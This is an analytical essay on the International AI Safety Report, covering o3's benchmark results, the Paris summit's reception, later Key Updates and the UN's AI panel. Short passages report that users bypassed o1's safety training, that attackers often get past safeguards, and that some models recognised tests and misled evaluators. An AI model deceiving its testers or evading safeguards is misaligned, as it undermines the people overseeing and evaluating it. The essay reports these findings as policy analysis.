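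The report offers two ways to ease the choice. One is an early warning system, in which a company or government decides in advance which measures to take if certain evidence appears. One company, for example, had promised extra layers of defence once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, so that uncertainty counts against release.

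Both approaches depend on good tests, and the full report acknowledges that these were immature. Users found ways around o1's safety training within days of its release. An early warning system built on immature tests could miss the danger, and a developer could present reassuring results for an unsafe model. The report claims only that these approaches "may reduce" the dilemma, which seems about right.

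### Precaution and the debate over evidence

The full report's conclusion drops the interim report's appeal to the precautionary principle. The corresponding sentence still refers to an urgent need and calls for resources, but it replaces "broker consensus" with "work towards international agreement". This change removed a contested justification and kept the demand, in slightly stronger terms. The evidence dilemma is a more neutral idea than the precautionary principle because it includes the drawbacks of acting too early as well as too late.

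Within weeks of publication, Stephen Casper, a member of the writing group for both versions, made a more pointed argument with two co-authors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warned that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before regulating. It compared calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when similar language served to delay regulation and protect industry.

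The comparison is limited because scientists already had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking causes cancer, whereas the evidence on loss of control in 2025 was thin and disputed. The history shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that every such demand is a delaying tactic or that weak evidence justifies costly rules.

The constructive part of the argument is more persuasive. Casper and colleagues want regulators to start by making it easier to identify, study and debate the risks. They discuss 15 regulatory goals of this kind and find substantial room to pursue them in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US. This approach weakens the dilemma, because a rule that produces information is useful even if the risk never materialises. Such rules would also help with a problem the full report describes, which is that companies know far more about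 their systems than governments or outside researchers do.

Later in 2025, Rishi Bommasani, also a member of the writing group, was the lead author of "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", published in *Science*. Seven of its 20 authors had worked on the full report as writers or senior advisers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* cites the *Science* paper.

Rules that produce evidence still require companies to spend time on testing and disclosure, and they cannot remove the need for judgement. A risk may emerge faster than anyone can study it, or the results may be ambiguous. When a company raises its own biological risk rating from low to medium, governments have more information, but they still have to decide how to respond to a medium risk.

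## The note on OpenAI's o3, the launch and the reception

Bengio's team faced a small version of the evidence dilemma themselves. On 20 December 2024, fifteen days after the evidence cut-off and forty days before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than those in the report's chapter on capabilities. OpenAI did not release the model, but it showed charts in a half-hour livestream and invited safety researchers to apply for early access. *Live blog* (Willison, 2024) covered the livestream minute by minute.

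Bengio put a two-page note on o3 at the front of the report. Leaving the model out would have made the report out of date before it appeared, and rewriting the chapter would have meant assessing a model that hardly anyone outside OpenAI could use. His team used a dagger to mark the passages the note affects, including the forecast of "slow to extremely rapid" progress and the evidence dilemma.

### Scores on four benchmarks

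The note contains a chart of how leading models had scored on four tests since June 2023. The table gives the o3 scores that OpenAI announced, taken from Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*, and the earlier ARC-AGI score, taken from Willison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | o3 | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Unpublished, advanced maths problems | 25.2% | about 2% |
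| ARC-AGI | Abstract visual puzzles | 75.7% or 87.5% | 32% (o1) |
| AIME 2024 | A maths competition for elite students | 96.7% | 83.3% (o1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 71.7% | 48.9% (o1) |

The o3 result on ARC-AGI surprised people most. The benchmark's puzzles are easy for humans, but language models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. Bengio wrote that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought such a breakthrough was out of reach.

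o3 has two ARC-AGI scores because OpenAI asked for tests at two levels of effort. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, o3 produced 6 samples per puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one. The second run took about 172 times as much computation and raised the score by 12 percentage points. At prices that ARC Prize updated later, a puzzle cost $26 in the first run and $4,560 in the second, while a person would do one for about $5. Two runs are too few to show how cost rises with score, but they suggest that the last few points are very expensive.

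There were other reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Bengio's chart plots o3 by its announcement date but every other model by its release date, which makes the recent rise look steeper. The caption discloses both this and the extra computation.

The note omits a problem with FrontierMath. Epoch AI built the benchmark, and its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Fortune (2025) covered the dispute eight days before the report came out, and two of Bengio's writers, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, worked at Epoch AI. Access to the solutions does not prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but a sentence about the arrangement would have helped readers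 judge the most dramatic increase on the chart.

### What Bengio inferred from o3

Bengio took the results as evidence that progress "may remain high or even accelerate". His argument relies on inference scaling, which may help developers overcome some limits of earlier models. The technique makes each answer more expensive, but Bengio pointed out that researchers were already bringing the cost down. He cited R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025. TechRepublic's *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* cites an estimate from *Nature* that an experiment costing over $370 with OpenAI's o1 would cost less than $10 with R1.

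OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, so François Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's analysis, could only guess that it searches through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model judging which look promising. He also read the scores differently, arguing that nobody could have reached them by giving GPT-4 more computation and that further progress therefore depends on new ideas.

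Chollet and Bengio can both be right, since inference scaling was itself a fairly new idea. But their readings give policymakers different things to watch. Bengio's implies that companies can make a good deal of further progress by spending more on the methods they already have, while Chollet's implies that the timing depends on when someone has the next new idea, which is much harder to predict.

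Bengio then asked readers to keep in mind that the report's risk assessments were written before these gains. Like earlier advances, o3 might matter for cyber and biological risks, jobs, energy use and loss of control. It might also help people defend against misuse. He added that AI developers' use of AI could affect how quickly the technology advances, and that this needed more study.

There was no public information about how o3 handled open-ended work, and Bengio wrote that nothing yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks. He did not revise any individual assessment. He was right not to, given the evidence he had, but this made the assessments harder for policymakers to use. After reading the nine pages on biological and chemical weapons, for example, they had to allow for an unknown amount of additional risk.

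### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and its scores were lower than those in the note. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on ARC-AGI at the model's low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, o3 often failed to return an answer. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version introduced that March, it scored below 3%. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the one tested in December, and that customers could not use as much computation as in those tests.

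The FrontierMath score also fell. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that Epoch AI's results were below OpenAI's claim. Epoch AI measured about 10%, though it used a different selection of problems and OpenAI may have allowed more computation. On SWE-bench Verified, the released model scored 62% in Epoch AI's listing, about ten points below the December score.

ARC Prize had verified the most surprising of OpenAI's December scores, so none of this means that OpenAI made them up. The scores came from a more expensive system than the one OpenAI later sold. Bengio had sensibly called them "early test results".

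The released model was still a clear advance. Epoch AI's *o3* page ranks it first among the 107 models Epoch tracked at the time. It also gives o3 a "time horizon" of two hours, compared with 39 minutes for o1. This means that o3 succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a person two hours.

Bengio's inference about the pace of progress held up better than the individual scores. By October 2025, he and his writers attributed many of the past year's biggest gains to inference scaling and new training methods that reward models for correct solutions. Several models had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems that July. Epoch AI has since lowered o3 to 83rd out of 240.

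### The projection for training compute

The full report projected that the largest models would use roughly 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026, now close, as the largest models of 2023. That requires compute to grow by a factor of about 4.6 a year, slightly faster than the fourfold trend.

Growth continued. According to the October 2025 update by Bengio and his writers, the four largest training runs up to then were all for models published that year. But this ranking doesn't show how much training runs grew, so it cannot confirm or refute the factor of 100. With less than a month of 2026 left, the projection is still unresolved.

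It has also become less useful as a guide to capabilities, because developers now get much of their improvement from computation they use after the initial training or while the model is answering. The full report partly anticipated this, warning that inference scaling could push total compute use even higher.

### The launch on 29 January 2025

Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, and Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, wrote a joint foreword to the full report. They put more weight on opportunity than Bengio did, calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", but insisted that people would not adopt AI without safety. They expected the report to be a basis for discussions at the summit in Paris two weeks later.

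The publicity was less careful than the report. Thirty countries and three international bodies had nominated only the 33 members of the advisory panel, out of 96 contributors. The UK government's announcement said they had "put forward" 100 experts, and it called the report a "global handbook on AI safety". Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) gives the correct number of contributors but also calls the report a handbook and repeats the mistake about nominations.

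"Handbook" was a poor choice of word, because a handbook tells people what to do and this report recommends no policies. Its writers called it a "snapshot" of a field where much of the science is not yet settled. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee on the same day, Kyle (2025) also used the figure of 100 but more modestly called the report "an important resource for policymakers".

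News outlets led with the gravest risks. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, opened with widespread job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok", and Euronews (2025) began similarly. Further down, the Associated Press story gave a fairer picture, explaining that the experts disagreed about both timing and scenarios and quoting Bengio as saying "nobody has a crystal ball".

Both outlets described the report as "backed by" 30 countries, including the United States and China, and called this rare cooperation between rivals. The point was topical because DeepSeek had shaken financial markets that week. But "backed" overstates what the governments had done. They had supported the project and nominated advisers, and the report's disclaimer states that it does not represent their views. The US government had also changed. Donald Trump took office nine days before publication and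 rescinded Joe Biden's AI safety policies on his first day.

Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 6 February. According to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), he said that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", and called for heavier international regulation. He also said he was terrified that humanity could disappear within ten years.

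These were Bengio's own opinions, and he was entitled to give them. But according to a photo caption in the same article, the report itself "pushed for tighter regulations", which it did not. The mistake is understandable, because Bengio, the report's best-known author, was arguing for regulation while presenting the report. A Chair who campaigns draws more attention to a survey but also makes it easier for opponents to dismiss it as advocacy.

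### The summit in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a deliberate shift from safety towards investment and adoption. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, announced more than €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

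The summit's official programme made little use of the report. The Paris declaration, published in full by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, does not mention it, whereas ministers at Seoul had at least "noted" the interim version. The declaration praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and on science it refers to a planned UN panel. Bengio was "omnipresent" at the side events, according to CSIS, but safety was far from the main focus.

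The Canadian list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed. The United States and the UK did not, and neither did Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia or Türkiye, all of which had nominated members of the report's advisory panel.

The report does not seem to have been the reason for either of the best-known refusals to sign the declaration, by Britain and the United States. A spokesperson for Britain, which had commissioned the report, said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The government of the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that JD Vance, the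 US vice president, used his visit to attack "excessive regulation" by the EU.

### Praise, complaints and replies

Chappaz had said at the launch that the work must continue "in the long term in the general interest", which makes its absence from a declaration drafted under French leadership more striking. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, accused the summit of sidelining the report's scientists. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that France had ignored the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the declaration. Its head, Max Tegmark, had called France "a wonderful champion of international collaboration" shortly before the summit.

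Bengio said that the science showed major risks on a timescale that leaders should take much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

France's answer was that safety had already received its share of attention. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for AI, told reporters that France did not want to talk "only about the risks" when there were real opportunities as well, according to The News International. This is a fair reason for a broader agenda, and the report itself acknowledges that governments need to consider benefits, but it is a weaker reason for omitting the report from the declaration when the summit's host had helped to introduce it. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, was more hopeful. She told Axios that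 she thought the right conversations were taking place in Paris, even if the official results showed little progress. Bengio's team had thanked her in the report for her comments and support.

A summit review published by AI for Good, a UN platform, criticized the report itself as long and "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach, which "looked to tools not rules". The second criticism is mistaken, because the report proposes no rules and its chapter on risk management mostly lists technical tools.

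The complaint about length is harder to answer. According to the same review, a former Chinese ambassador to the UK suggested "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"). This was presumably Fu Ying, now at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* reported her testy exchange with Bengio. The report does open with two pages of key findings and an executive summary, so ministers did not need to read all of it.

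Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member who had found the interim report too negative, was more satisfied with the full one. He told Silicon Republic (*'The stakes are high'*, 2025) that Irish experts had objected to how earlier drafts treated human rights and that, "in fairness", the team in the UK had addressed this. He also defended the focus on risk, saying that the report's purpose was to examine what could go wrong. He therefore regarded at least part of the second of his two printed objections as resolved.

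### Key Updates and a second edition

A two-page note was enough to cover one announcement in the last weeks before publication, but there was no similar way to cover developments during the rest of the year. In October 2025, Bengio began publishing "Key Updates", shorter reports that appear between editions. In the foreword to the first, he wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes sometimes happened within weeks.

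The First Key Update covered capabilities and what they meant for several risks, including biological weapons, cyber attacks and human oversight. Unlike the note on o3, it had a writing group and received technical feedback from the advisory panel. It also reported that some models had recognised in laboratory tests that they were being evaluated and had misled the testers, though it was unclear whether this would happen in ordinary use.

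The second, published by Bengio in November, dealt with safeguards. At least 12 companies now had frameworks describing how they would test and restrict more capable models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. But sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

The timing only partly solved the problem, because policymakers waited more than eight months for the first update, then received it, a second update and a new edition within about four months.

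That edition came out on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) made several changes in response to weaknesses in the first. They used research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios, where the 2025 report had offered only a range from slow to extremely rapid progress. They also restricted the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This excluded bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which was the topic the full report had expanded most. The reference list starts on page 157, compared with page 230 in 2025.

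OpenAI was not among the reviewers in 2025 but is on the new list. The new edition names 29 countries that nominated panel members, and the United States is not one of them. Both Key Updates had still described a panel with representatives from 30 countries. *TIME* ran the headline "U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report" on the day the new edition came out.

### The UN's own panel

Bengio and colleagues said the narrower scope was partly meant to complement the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Paris declaration had mentioned in place of the report. The panel has 40 experts and first met in New York on 3 March 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

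The panel is quite different from the slow, heavily governmental UN report that Pouget and colleagues had proposed. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the panel must report every year, can publish shorter briefs in between and is independent of governments. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, but richer countries fiercely opposed this. In these respects the panel is more like Bengio's report than the IPCC.

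The panel differs mainly in having many more member states and no rulebook. UN members could not agree on detailed procedures, so the panel's leaders have to write their own, including those on conflicts of interest. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence, because four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.
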